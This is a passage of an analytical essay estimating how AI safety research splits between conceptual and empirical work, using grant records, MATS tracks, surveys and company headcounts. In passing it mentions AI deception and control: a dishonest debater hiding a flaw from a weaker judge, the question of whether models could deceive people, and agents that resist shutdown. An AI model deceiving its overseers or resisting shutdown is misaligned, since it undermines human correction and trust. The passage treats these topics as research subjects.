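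**The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)** made small grants, many of them to individuals, so its records could fill in some of the independent researchers missing from McAleese's 2025 headcount. It reported grants in batches. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) covered 18 grantees and $982,469 and was, by its own account, substantially delayed. By 2026 the fund had not posted a report for a long time. Its managers then decided to shut it down, as they explain in *Closing the LTFF*. Up to three quarters of the remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new grant round shared by several funders, and the rest will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Anyone following small grants over time will therefore have to combine records from different funders.

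**Manifund** is a crowdfunding platform where, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, everything is public. Readers can look at the proposals, so its grants are good candidates for sorting by method.

**The Alignment Project**, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with other funders, comes closest to recording whether the work it funds is empirical or conceptual. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists topics roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. But this ordering applies to a call for proposals and doesn't classify the resulting grants.

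UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first awards and describes three of the projects. Economists at Yale and MIT will apply the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, which is conceptual work. Physicists at Stanford will test a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which combines theory with experiments. The nonprofit LawZero will develop an AI system that is safe by design, which could involve a good deal of both theory and experiments.

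UK AISI has a full list of awardees, but sorting it into empirical and conceptual work wouldn't show how the field as a whole divides. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates. A second round may not be available for comparison soon, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

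**The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)**, another British government funder, runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI, which aims for mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. A grant with that aim could pay for proofs or for building and testing software. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, so adding the two programmes' funding together could count some of its money twice.

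The funders' grants differ enormously in size. The averages below are arithmetic on totals from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* and AISI.

| Funder | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | 226 | $400 million | $1.8 million |
| SFF, 2025 | 89 | $35 million | $390,000 |
| Manifund, 2025 | 234 | $6 million | $26,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 | £27 million | £450,000 |

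If every Manifund grant went to conceptual work and every Coefficient Giving grant went to something else, conceptual work would account for 51% of the two funders' grants by number and 1.5% by money.

### Tallies by funder and by topic

People have used grant totals to describe the field since at least *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which warned that other measures, such as the number of active people, might matter more. McAleese, who made the headcounts, also tallies grants in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The January 2025 update estimates that funders gave $111.2 million for AI safety in 2024, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $13.2 million from SFF. He divides the money by funder, not by method. He leaves out near-term concerns such as fairness and privacy, but his examples of AI safety grants include the Centre for the Governance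 of AI, so the total covers more than technical research.

It is hard to say how much more, but Transformer estimates in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) That is under a fifth of McAleese's figure for the same funder and year, so an estimate of the conceptual share would change about fivefold depending on which total is the denominator.

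Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens to write a landscape analysis, which reviews 34 areas of interest and identifies 77 organisations. Dickens narrowed his review to advocacy on AI risk and to making advanced AI go well for animals. He set technical research aside because it already gets more money and other people know it better. The summary of his report suggests that work on getting safety ideas adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research, but this figure doesn't show how the research money divides. Dickens also writes that he made no serious attempt to estimate the volume of either research or advocacy.

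*A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) shows what Open Philanthropy, a large funder, was looking for. It offered roughly $40 million over five months and described 21 research areas. It marked its eight favourite topics with a star and three for which it would set a high bar with a dagger.

Two of the 21 areas are clearly conceptual:

- theoretical study of inductive biases, meaning why training leads a model to one solution over another that fits the data equally well
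- conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI, which has a dagger

Two more could count as either empirical or conceptual. One, also marked with a dagger, is new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, where applicants could propose almost anything. The other, the only one of the four with a star, is estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure, which needs both mathematics and a model to try it on.

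Between 10% and 19% of the areas are conceptual, and none of the clearly conceptual ones is a favourite. This range can't be read as a share of the $40 million, because the areas had no separate budgets and Open Philanthropy expected to fund some projects outside them. It also said the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. The call is decent evidence of what one very large funder wanted in early 2025, but weak evidence of what researchers were doing.

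### Sorting 20 grants from one list

The SFF list is a reasonable place to try sorting grants because it is nearly complete, recent and short. SFF recommended $34.3 million in that round, though much of it went to policy groups, journalism, biosecurity and other areas.

Since the purpose column is nearly useless, the wording of the rows would settle perhaps four of the 20 grants used here. The rest depend on what the recipients are known for. The rule was:

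1. Keep a row if the recipient mainly does technical AI safety research, or trains or hosts people who do. Leave out policy and advocacy groups, general mathematics institutes, and recipients whose work is hard to identify.
2. Call the grant conceptual if the recipient is known mainly for arguments, definitions or proofs, and empirical if it is known mainly for experiments with AI systems or tests of them.
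3. Leave the grant unsorted if the recipient is known for both or supports many people who use different methods.
4. Count the full amount recommended.

Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| Group | Recipients | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Agent Foundations Field Network, for technical research (165) and algorithm design (79); CORAL (140); David Lorell (230); Eisenstat Research Program (593); James Payor (202); John Wentworth (258); Live Theory (128) | 8 | 1,795 |
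| Empirical | Center for AI Safety (289); Compassion in Machine Learning (83); FAR AI (919); METR (548); Palisade Research (1,133); a language-processing group at the University of Toronto (101) | 6 | 3,073 |
| Unsorted | ACS Research (706); AI Safety Camp (200); Center on Long-Term Risk (200); MATS (289); PIBBSS (1,014); Timaeus (276) | 6 | 2,685 |
| Total | | 20 | 7,553 |

Conceptual work gets 8 of the 20 grants (40%) and $1.8 million of the $7.6 million (24%). The share by money is lower because the average empirical grant is more than twice the size of the average conceptual one. Leaving out the unsorted grants raises the shares to 57% by number and 37% by money.

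The unsorted grants are the biggest problem. If they all paid for conceptual work, its share would be 70% by number and 59% by money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) took a similar approach to the same list, using recipients' websites to work out a minimum and a maximum for each cause and then averaging the two. For AI the minimum was $28.2 million and the maximum $30.6 million, so the exact position within the range hardly matters. Here the same rule would give conceptual work 42% by money, halfway between 24% and 59%, but there is no good reason to trust the midpoint of such a wide range.

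Some placements are also debatable. Live Theory and the algorithm design grant are the least certain of the conceptual ones, and moving both to the unsorted group would lower the conceptual shares to 30% by number and 21% by money. The list also includes two mathematical institutes, Topos and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute. Counting both as conceptual safety research would raise the shares to 45% by number and 27% by money.

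MIRI could change the estimate more than any of these. SFF recommended $1.6 million for it, nearly as much as for the eight conceptual grants together. The rule excludes MIRI because it has moved to advocacy. Counting it as a theory group would make the conceptual share 43% by number of grants and 37% by money.

The split also depends on whether matching pledges count as grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made part of its 2025 recommendations as matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors give too. These pledges make up 71% of the money recommended for the empirical group and 4% of the money for the conceptual group. The conceptual share of the money is 24% with the pledges and 47% without them. How many pledges other donors match will determine which figure is closer to what the recipients eventually receive.

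The split also varies with who evaluates the applications. SFF had twelve evaluators in three panels, and for these 20 grants the conceptual share of the money was 34% on the Main Track, 20% on the Freedom Track and zero on the Fairness Track. The three Fairness Track evaluators included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who reviewed the 383 safety papers. Their panel recommended only $202,000 for the 20 grants, all for empirical groups, so the zero is weak evidence by itself. Still, twelve evaluators with a different mix of interests could easily have produced a conceptual share well above or below 24% from the same applications.

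SFF's split is still not an estimate for the whole field. SFF funds Wentworth, Lorell and Payor as individuals, while McAleese's 2025 table lists almost only organisations. SFF is also small compared with Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving's technical grants resemble its 2025 call, the conceptual share across both funders would be much closer to the call's 10% to 19% than to SFF's 24%.

### Why money and headcount differ

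Experimental work costs more per person, mostly because of computing and engineering. McAleese used tax returns to calculate the ratio of total expenses to wages at two nonprofits. The ratio was 1.6 at MIRI, which was then known for theory, and 3.3 at Redwood Research, which runs experiments. If two such organisations each paid $1 million in wages to the same number of people, the theorists would be half the staff but account for about a third of the spending ($1.6 million of $4.9 million).

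If those ratios held for the 14 sorted SFF grants, the conceptual grants would cover about $1.12 million in wages and the empirical ones about $0.93 million, which would raise the conceptual share from 37% to 55%. This estimate is rough because the ratios come from only two organisations, and an independent researcher presumably has a lower ratio than an institute with an office. Still, the direction of the correction seems right, and conceptual work's share of the money will usually be smaller than its share of the funded people.

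Some grants cover research expenses but no salaries. Open Philanthropy, for example, offered to pay for cloud computing, access to AI models and data from human raters. Theorists rarely need such grants, which add to empirical spending without adding anyone to the headcount.

Grant records also differ from actual spending in their timing. Open Philanthropy said that the projects it funds typically last between six months and two years, and a database usually lists the whole amount under the award date. Suppose a funder awards $1 million for a two-year experiment and $250,000 for a one-year theory project in the same year. The conceptual share of that year's awards is 20%. If both teams spend evenly, the conceptual share of spending is 33% in the first year and zero in the second. These differences may average out over a few hundred grants, but they won't if experiments attract longer grants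 on average, which could well be the case.

General support and fellowships are harder to correct for because the information isn't in the record. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, accounts for 13% of the money in the SFF example. Its fellows do both kinds of work, so dividing the grant would mean finding out what each fellow did and cost. The same is true of MATS and AI Safety Camp. A program may also choose its fellows after receiving the grant, in which case even the funder couldn't have filled in a method field correctly when it made the award.

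Finally, AI companies pay their own safety staff, and grant databases don't include this spending. McAleese estimated it at $32 million a year for four companies by multiplying the size of their safety teams by an average salary, then doubling the result to cover other costs. Judging by published papers, company research seems to be mostly experimental, so grant records probably overstate the conceptual share of all spending on safety research. The overstatement may grow if donors see that companies already pay for experiments and decide to fund other work.

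## Surveys, training programmes and insiders' estimates

Researchers know how they divide their time between experiments and conceptual work, so a survey could provide the fractional count that public records can't. But people who have surveyed or interviewed them have mostly asked about other things, such as which research looks promising or whom an organisation wants to hire.

### AE Studio's 2024 survey

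*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers. The three work for AE Studio, which recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible one. About 18% said they helped lead an alignment organisation, and roughly 40% had been in the field for at least two years.

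Berg and colleagues asked respondents about their role in the field, but the results they highlight concern personality, values and opinions. They don't report how many respondents run experiments.

The respondents generally didn't think existing research covered the plausible approaches well or was on track to solve alignment. They were most enthusiastic about evals and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theory, so their dissatisfaction with the field's coverage wasn't simply a wish for more conceptual work. The ranking doesn't show what they worked on, since someone can find interpretability promising and still choose theory because few others do it.

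"Theory" is also a loose category here. Berg and colleagues took their categories from the 2023 Shallow Review and expected the "neglected approaches" that AE Studio favours to fall under theory, but Arb Research calls the company's approach empirical.

The recruitment method would be a problem even if the survey had asked about methods. Suppose 30 of a field's 600 researchers do conceptual work, and they are more likely than the other 570 to read the forum where the survey appears. If 15 of the 30 answer, along with 110 of the others, 12% of respondents do conceptual work, although the true share is 5%. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 19% and miss the true value, because it accounts only for random sampling error.

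It's hard to tell whether AE Studio's sample leaned this way. Respondents named employers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, but none named Google DeepMind, MIRI or ARC. Some didn't name an employer, so the list may be incomplete.

### Research tracks at MATS

MATS matches early-career researchers ("scholars") with experienced mentors for about ten weeks. For several cohorts, it has published the share of scholars in each research track. The first two columns below come from a MATS organiser's reply to comments on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, and the third comes from MATS's account of how it selects mentors.

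| Track | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2024 (planned) | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% | 23% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 17% | 22% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Everything else | 21% | 21% | 23% |

Interpretability's share nearly halved in a year while the share for "everything else" hardly changed, so most of the movement was from one largely experimental subject to others. The organiser described the first of these cohorts as the "most empirical research dominated" that MATS had run.

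In Winter 2024–25, "everything else" consisted of governance (8 of 77 scholars) and "agency" (10 scholars). Agency covers agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, value learning, and "shard theory", an account of how training shapes a system's values. It is the track closest to conceptual work, and it had 13% of all scholars, or 14% excluding those in governance. But some people in that track run experiments, and some in interpretability do mathematics, so the conceptual share could be higher or lower.

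For the same cohort, MATS also labelled mentors empirical or theoretical. It calls these labels somewhat subjective and says some mentors fit neither. It gave each scholar their mentor's label, so a scholar who spent the programme on proofs under a mainly experimental mentor would count as empirical.

MATS has since made method part of its track names. Its *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 34 research streams under "Empirical" and 6 under "Theory" for Winter 2027. Four streams appear under both, so the two tracks contain 36 distinct streams. One of the four belongs to Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, the founders of Simplex, which McAleese labelled "interpretability".

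| How the four shared streams count | Theory, of 36 streams | Theory, without 7 biosecurity streams |
|---|---|---|
| As empirical | 6% | 7% |
| Half each | 11% | 14% |
| As theory | 17% | 21% |

Adding the four streams under "Strategy and Forecasting", which Carlsmith would probably call conceptual, would raise the 17% to 25%.

These are shares of streams, not people, and streams vary a lot in size. In Winter 2023–24, one mentor had 10 of the 63 scholars. The new tracks also aren't comparable with the old ones, because someone who runs experiments on cooperation would have been under "agency" in 2024 but would probably be under "Empirical" now.

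### Who gets into the programme

The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* explains that the organisers choose mentors first and then decide how many scholars each one gets. The split between tracks therefore depends mainly on which mentors they pick, rather than on how many people apply to each track.

Twelve advisors rated the people who applied to be MATS mentors for Winter 2024–25. Six of the advisors worked on control or red-teaming and one on agent foundations. MATS accepted 11 of 18 applicants in oversight and control (61%), 6 of 15 in agency (40%), and 7 of 24 in interpretability (29%). It generally took everyone with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, then added some lower-rated applicants to make the research more varied, partly to offset any bias among the advisors. These additions make the cohort even less like a random sample of the field.

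A commenter on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* made much the same complaint when organisers cited scholars' interests to explain why so many wanted jobs at the large AI companies. The commenter said MATS was partly responsible for those interests because it had chosen both the mentors and the scholars.

The MATS organisers estimated that a cohort had about 60 scholars and the field about 500 technical researchers, and they worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might steer the whole field. If most scholars stay in AI safety, a few years of cohorts could noticeably change the split between empirical and conceptual work.

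### What employers want

MATS staff also interviewed 31 people in early 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, to find out what kinds of researcher the field needed. Yams, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, sort researchers into three types:

- Connectors come up with new research directions and link theory to current experiments.
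- Iterators run experiments quickly and use the results to choose the next ones.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful for managing people and projects.

Most connectors can design and run experiments, so they are not the same as conceptual researchers. Examples of connectors include Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research.

Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted iterators most, and so did organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs. Organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs wanted amplifiers most. One of the authors told a reader that many interviewees had said things like "50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors". That would make connectors 2% or 3% of new hires.

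This is close to the 2% of staff in McAleese's clearly conceptual categories, but the two figures measure different things. As yams and colleagues explain, most small organisations form around one connector's idea, and that founder then needs people to test it. A reader likened asking organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The interviewers also found that many aspiring connectors were applying to MATS, so low demand from organisations didn't mean few people wanted to do this work.

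Demand covers only the people organisations want to hire next, so it can differ from the split among everyone already working. Suppose 10 of a field's 100 researchers do conceptual work, and organisations then hire 19 experimenters and one theorist. The conceptual share of hires is 5%, but the conceptual share of the field only falls from 10% to about 9%. Demand could even be highest for the rarest kind of researcher, if organisations wanted people they couldn't find.

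MATS did 23 more interviews in late 2025. Organisations still preferred iterators, but most of the technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experiments. MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. A reader who asked how well the 2024 findings had held up was told that nobody had formally checked.

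Both rounds of interviews probably underrepresent independent theorists. Someone who works alone has no vacancies to fill, so a survey of hiring needs will rarely include them.

### "Almost nobody"

In *PSA*, a short LessWrong post from June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett claimed that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later called the original title unnecessarily provocative and narrowed it to people "directly working on superintelligent alignment".

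Nguyen and Barnett don't give a number. They list the people they know of:

- ARC
- "probably" Sequent, an organisation announced the day before
- parts of Google DeepMind, for agent foundations and some work on debate
- scattered people at universities or working independently
- a last entry that consists of two question marks

McAleese's 2025 table has 4 FTEs at ARC and 30 at Google DeepMind. Counting all 34 would give less than 6% of his total of 604 FTEs, and only parts of DeepMind are on the list. The scattered people and Sequent would raise the share, but nobody has counted them.

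One commenter on *PSA* estimated that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, including research on supervising more capable systems, interpretability, red-teaming, and how training generalises. The commenter agreed that incremental improvements had received much more investment than methods meant to work at any level of capability, but thought it a stretch to say incremental work wasn't alignment. If "a few hundred" means 200 to 300, it is 33% to 50% of McAleese's total. The commenter gave no list either, so this estimate is also a guess.

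The two estimates differ mostly because they count different things as direct work on the problem. Nguyen and Barnett say they aren't sure exactly where to draw the line, and that little work *unarguably* qualifies. That test is strict, since one reasonable objection is enough to exclude a project.

### Target and method

Nguyen and Barnett count people by the kind of AI system their research is supposed to help with. Neither their list nor the commenter's estimate measures the split between empirical and conceptual work, which is a difference in method. The examples below are inferences from the definitions used here.

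| | Aimed at superhuman systems | Aimed at current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Agent foundations | An argument that a particular model is safe to release |
| Empirical | Experiments on whether debate helps weaker judges supervise stronger systems | Training a chatbot to be more honest |

People easily confuse direct alignment work with conceptual work because nobody can experiment on a superhuman system yet, so work aimed at one is often conceptual. But researchers can experiment on weaker systems and hope the results carry over. Most of the few hundred people in the commenter's estimate seem to work this way, so if the estimate is right, a large part of the field could be doing direct alignment work, with very little of it conceptual.

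The same confusion appears in the replies to *PSA*. One commenter thought theoretical alignment was in a slump and contrasted it with "applied alignment, working with current models". Another answered that ARC does theory but intends its methods for language models. A third asked why ARC's "ambitious, speculative version" of interpretability should count when other interpretability research didn't.

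Counting by target also requires a forecast of which methods will work on superhuman models. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 post with a similar message, objects to reinforcement learning from human feedback on the grounds that people won't be able to supervise such models reliably. Someone who expects the method to keep working, perhaps with improvements, would count many more researchers. The count also depends on which superhuman systems are meant. A commenter on *PSA* pointed out that techniques for the first superintelligent systems might be much easier to find than techniques that work at any level of capability.

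### Whom an insider knows

Nguyen and Barnett could list only people they had heard of, and researchers from CORAL, Geodesic Research and AE Studio replied that they worked on alignment too. These corrections are useful, but people have a reason to call their own work alignment when a widely read post says that hardly anyone is doing it. Self-description could also distort a survey about methods. Yams and colleagues say that having a complete model of how AI could become dangerous seems to be "high-status" in the field, which might lead some experimenters to overstate how much conceptual work they do.

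Comparing two insiders' lists gives a rough idea of how many people both have missed. Suppose one insider names 40 conceptual researchers, another names 30, and 20 people appear on both lists. The first insider named 20 of the second one's 30 people, or two thirds. If the first insider also named two thirds of all conceptual researchers, there are 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different people, so both insiders missed about 10.

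This only works if the insiders know people independently of each other. If they go to the same events, their lists will overlap more. With 25 shared names instead of 20, the estimate would fall from 60 to 48, even if the real number was still 60. Two insiders from Berkeley would probably miss many of the same people, such as a mathematician in another country who never posts on LessWrong.

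## Company staff, academics and AI agents left out of the counts

McAleese's count of 604 FTEs probably leaves out many people, and the conceptual share depends on which of them are added. Including a few hundred engineers who train chatbots would lower that share, while including a few dozen mathematicians who never call their work safety research could make it several times larger.

### Safety teams at the AI companies

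The large AI companies don't say how many safety researchers they employ, but Arb Research gives upper limits for late 2025 as a percentage of each company's staff.

| Company | Safety team as a share of all staff |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Google DeepMind | Under 3% |
| OpenAI | Under 3% |
| Meta | Under 2% |
| xAI | Under 1% |

(One copy of this table has lost its company names, but other rows, such as each company's forecast for automated AI research, make it fairly clear which column is which.)

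The Glass.ai count mentioned earlier covers four of the five. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, asked the companies for staffing figures, got none, and turned to Glass.ai. According to the full column, which Mint reprinted, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so safety staff made up at most 3.4%.

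Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Its count of 373 included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. It also included people working on security and on keeping chatbots from sending users into psychosis. The count is therefore too broad for alignment research and probably incomplete. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called it too low and declined to supply a better number.

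Anthropic's explanation was that safety is embedded across its key teams. If so, a proper count would require knowing what fraction of their time hundreds of people spend on safety, and even Anthropic probably doesn't have that figure.

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public allows a rough update of its figures. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the last twelve months. Dividing the first figure by the second implies about 5,000 employees, or somewhat more, since revenue over twelve months must be higher. Arb Research's limit of 5 percent would then be about 250 people, so Anthropic could have twice the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found and still be under it, assuming the limit still holds after a year of rapid growth.

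None of this shows how many of these people do conceptual work. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, none of them named as a theory team. Several, including the trust and safety and societal impacts teams, may do little alignment research of any kind. But it also names three philosophers there: Amanda Askell, Ben Levinstein and Carlsmith, whose essays come up throughout this subject. Mint notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's "constitution", an 84-page set of moral guidelines for its model Claude. Google DeepMind's safety teams include the Causal Incentives Working Group, which does a good deal of theory, and a mitigations team whose tasks include banning accounts.

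Replacing McAleese's 70 FTEs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the 373 people at the four companies raises his total to about 907, which is a little high because it counts OpenAI's staff twice. If all the company staff run experiments, the 12 FTEs in his clearly conceptual categories are 1.3% of the new total. If 5% of the company staff do conceptual work, the share is 3.4%. A handful of conceptual researchers at each company would be enough to keep the share from falling.

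Counting what companies publish avoids the staffing problem but has the same problem as counting papers. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* compares three companies by their outputs. Its author says the analysis's biggest fault is treating every output as an identical unit, and suggests using preprints instead of blog posts and perhaps weighting them by number of authors.

### Are post-training staff alignment researchers?

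The largest disputed group is the post-training staff, whom Arb Research lists under iterative alignment at 500 or more FTEs. That is nearly as many people as in McAleese's entire table.

One argument for counting these researchers is that someone who trains a chatbot to stop inventing sources is trying to make it do what its designers want. If that aim defines alignment research, the work qualifies even if the person has never thought about superintelligence.

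The case for counting people who work on post-training is stronger for someone who expects the same methods to work on much more capable systems. Arb Research lists what that person would have to believe, including that language models don't seem very dangerous, that progress is generally smooth, that training doesn't produce models with their own inner optimiser, and that a model would find it hard to deceive people without practice. Anyone who rejects most of these assumptions will probably see post-training as product development that makes chatbots more polite.

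But even an optimist has a reason to leave most of the 500 post-training staff out of the count. Their teams also teach models to write better code and follow formatting instructions, and companies would employ them even if nobody worried about misalignment. If they spend a fifth of their time on alignment, they add 100 FTEs rather than 500. The fifth is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured the fraction.

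The papers listed under the agenda don't help much, because they seem to represent a different group of people from the headcount. The four researchers that Arb Research names for the post-training part, Adam Gleave, Anca Dragan, Jacob Steinhardt and Rohin Shah, are all well known for safety research. Many of the 16 papers deal with honesty, manipulation or flattery, and one, *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, looks theoretical from its title. The 500 people in the headcount are mostly on product teams, so a conceptual share worked out from papers mostly by safety researchers wouldn't apply to them.

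### Academics who don't call it safety

University researchers are harder to count than company staff because so many work on related topics. Robustness, interpretability, verification and parts of game theory could all matter for alignment, but most people in those fields have never applied for an AI safety grant.

A model from 2020 shows one way to estimate their contribution. It started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied by the share of their work that might help with long-term alignment. The formula for that share was:

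relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that goes into making systems more capable, and S is the share that goes into the safety of present systems. CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with present safety, and SL is the share of present safety work that carries over to aligning much more advanced systems. The first term covers people who help by accident while building better systems, and the second covers people who already work on safety, but for today's systems.

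The table uses invented inputs: 90,000 academics, C at 90%, S at 2% and CS at 5%. Only SL changes.

| Share of present safety work that carries over (SL) | Relevant share of academic AI work | Equivalent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.065% | 59 |
| 10% | 0.65% | 585 |
| 30% | 1.95% | 1,755 |

The result is directly proportional to SL, which nobody knows how to measure. The model also includes an assumption that a unit of this neighbouring work was 80% less effective than work aimed at advanced AI, which would cut the middle row from 585 to 117. That discount makes sense for judging how neglected a problem is, which was the model's purpose, but a count of people should leave it out because each researcher counts once, however useful their work is.

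In the model, academics in neighbouring fields contributed at least on the same order as people working explicitly on risks from advanced AI. The person who built it was highly confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in the particular numbers, which seems reasonable. The inputs date from 2020, and the academic field has changed too much since then for them to be any use for a current estimate.

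Critics mostly disputed the relevance figures. One argued that alignment needs focused attention, and that research aimed at something else will probably not help much with the core problems. Someone who agrees would set SL close to zero, which removes almost all of the thousands of academics from the denominator. Another critic thought the model missed a great deal of commercial work, since companies that deploy AI in hospitals, for example, have to deal with models that fail on unfamiliar images.

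People who know a group can better estimate how much of its work is relevant. In a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence pointed out that McAleese had counted 25 FTEs there, although the centre covers a very broad range of ethics, governance and humanities topics. The researcher thought maybe a quarter of that total, or about 6 FTEs, was relevant to governing transformative AI. Much of that quarter came from a programme that mainly does technical evaluations, so a technical headcount could have included it.

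Even insiders struggle to count their organization's researchers, before deciding whose work is relevant. One member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI could only estimate that its Berkeley branch had the equivalent of 8 to 11 alignment researchers in 2018, because new PhD students arrived in August and some of the summer interns stayed on.

Adding academics could raise the conceptual share a lot. About a third of the papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's chart are theoretical. If the same were true of the 585 academics in the middle row, 195 of them would be theorists. The clearly conceptual total would go from 12 of 604 FTEs to 207 of 1,189, or from 2% to 17%. But many of those theorists would be proving results about ordinary machine learning, and SL was supposed to settle whether that counts as alignment research.

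### Work that stays private

The agenda inventory and the headcounts both rely largely on public information, which Arb Research says leaves its review "off by some additional unknown factor."

Half-finished arguments tend to stay in private documents, and AI companies keep many of their experiments private. Which of these accounts for more of the work missing from the counts is a matter of opinion. The person who built the 2020 academic model reported meeting several academics who were interested in alignment but had never shown it publicly, though that doesn't show what kind of work they did.

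The nearest thing to data is Arb Research's list of three organisations that were active in 2025 but had no public technical output that Arb knew of: Conjecture, Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs. None of them is known as a theory group, but three organisations are far too few to show a pattern, and a list of organisations leaves out theorists who work alone.

MIRI is an example of how little outsiders can tell about an organisation's research. It had a small staff and was one of the most closely watched organisations in the field, yet in 2020 people who followed it disagreed about how its research had divided since 2016. One claim was that about half had gone into an agenda on machine-learning systems. Another person familiar with the field replied that MIRI had never done much on that agenda, because the key researchers had left, and that it had since done a lot of nonpublic work. This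 person didn't know how the nonpublic work related to the old agenda or what fraction of the total it made up.

If the counts miss 300 company experimenters, adding them would lower the clearly conceptual share from 2.0% of the total (12 FTEs) to 1.3%. If the counts miss 30 independent theorists instead, adding them would raise the share to 6.6%. Adding both groups would raise it to 4.5%. The 30 theorists would change the share more than the 300 experimenters, which is a good reason to look for missing theorists first.

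### Experiments done by AI agents

Arb Research's table of safety staff carries a joking note, "Not counting the AIs", but that omission matters more now. According to Mint, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Average daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was 45 times its 2024 level.

These figures come from a document meant to sell shares, and they cover the whole company. Code is also a poor measure of research. An engineer with 45 times as much code certainly hasn't run 45 times as many useful experiments, since somebody still has to choose the experiments, pay for the computing and interpret the results. But unless nearly all of the extra code is worthless, an experimenter at such a company now does considerably more work than one did in 2024, while still counting as one FTE in every headcount.

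In a hypothetical team of ten, eight people run experiments and two do conceptual work. AI agents then triple each experimenter's output but don't speed up conceptual work. The conceptual share of staff is still 20%, but if work is measured by how many people it would have required without AI, the conceptual share is 2 out of 26, or about 8%. If agents also doubled the two theorists' output, that share would be 4 out of 28, or about 14%.

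It is unclear how much AI agents help theorists. Agents can also write proofs and draft arguments, and proofs can at least be checked. But if Carlsmith is right that people judge conceptual research mainly by thinking and arguing about it, a theorist who has agents write twenty threat models still has to read and judge each one. This suggests that agents are speeding up experimental work more than conceptual work, but the size of the difference is unknown.

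So staff numbers can still show which skills organisations employ, but they are no longer a reasonable measure of the amount of experimental work, at least at companies that use AI agents this heavily.

### The same theorists in a larger field

Holding the number of conceptual researchers fixed while varying the rest of the total is the simplest way to show the effect of the denominator. McAleese's 2025 categories give 12 conceptual FTEs on a narrow reading and 40 on a generous one.

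| Who is in the denominator | FTEs | Share with 12 conceptual FTEs | Share with 40 conceptual FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's active technical organisations | 604 | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| The same plus 500 post-training staff | 1,104 | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| A broad field that also takes in academics and more company staff | 3,000 | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The figure of 3,000 is illustrative, but it falls within the range given by adding up the agenda inventory's staff estimates. The share falls by a factor of about 16 from the top right of the table to the bottom left, even though no theorists leave the field.

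Keeping the numerator fixed is fairly safe for the second row, since post-training teams presumably employ few theorists, but much less safe for the third row. If 5% of the 2,396 people added to McAleese's table did conceptual work, they would contribute about 120 FTEs. The narrow count would then be 132 of 3,000, or 4.4%, more than double the original 2.0%. The generous count would be 160, or 5.3%, a little below the original 6.6%.

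## Projects that fit neither label

Counting more people doesn't settle how to classify researchers whose work is part argument and part experiment. Four examples of such work are AI debate, the Alignment Research Center's attempt to explain neural networks mathematically, Timaeus's studies of how networks develop during training, and Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown.

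### Debate

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they also proved that, in an idealised version, a judge with little computing power can watch a suitably structured debate and get the right answer to problems far too hard for that judge to solve alone. The debaters keep splitting the question into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can check.

Experiments then exposed a flaw, which Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater could split an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest opponent couldn't find the mistake, even when both debaters knew there was one.

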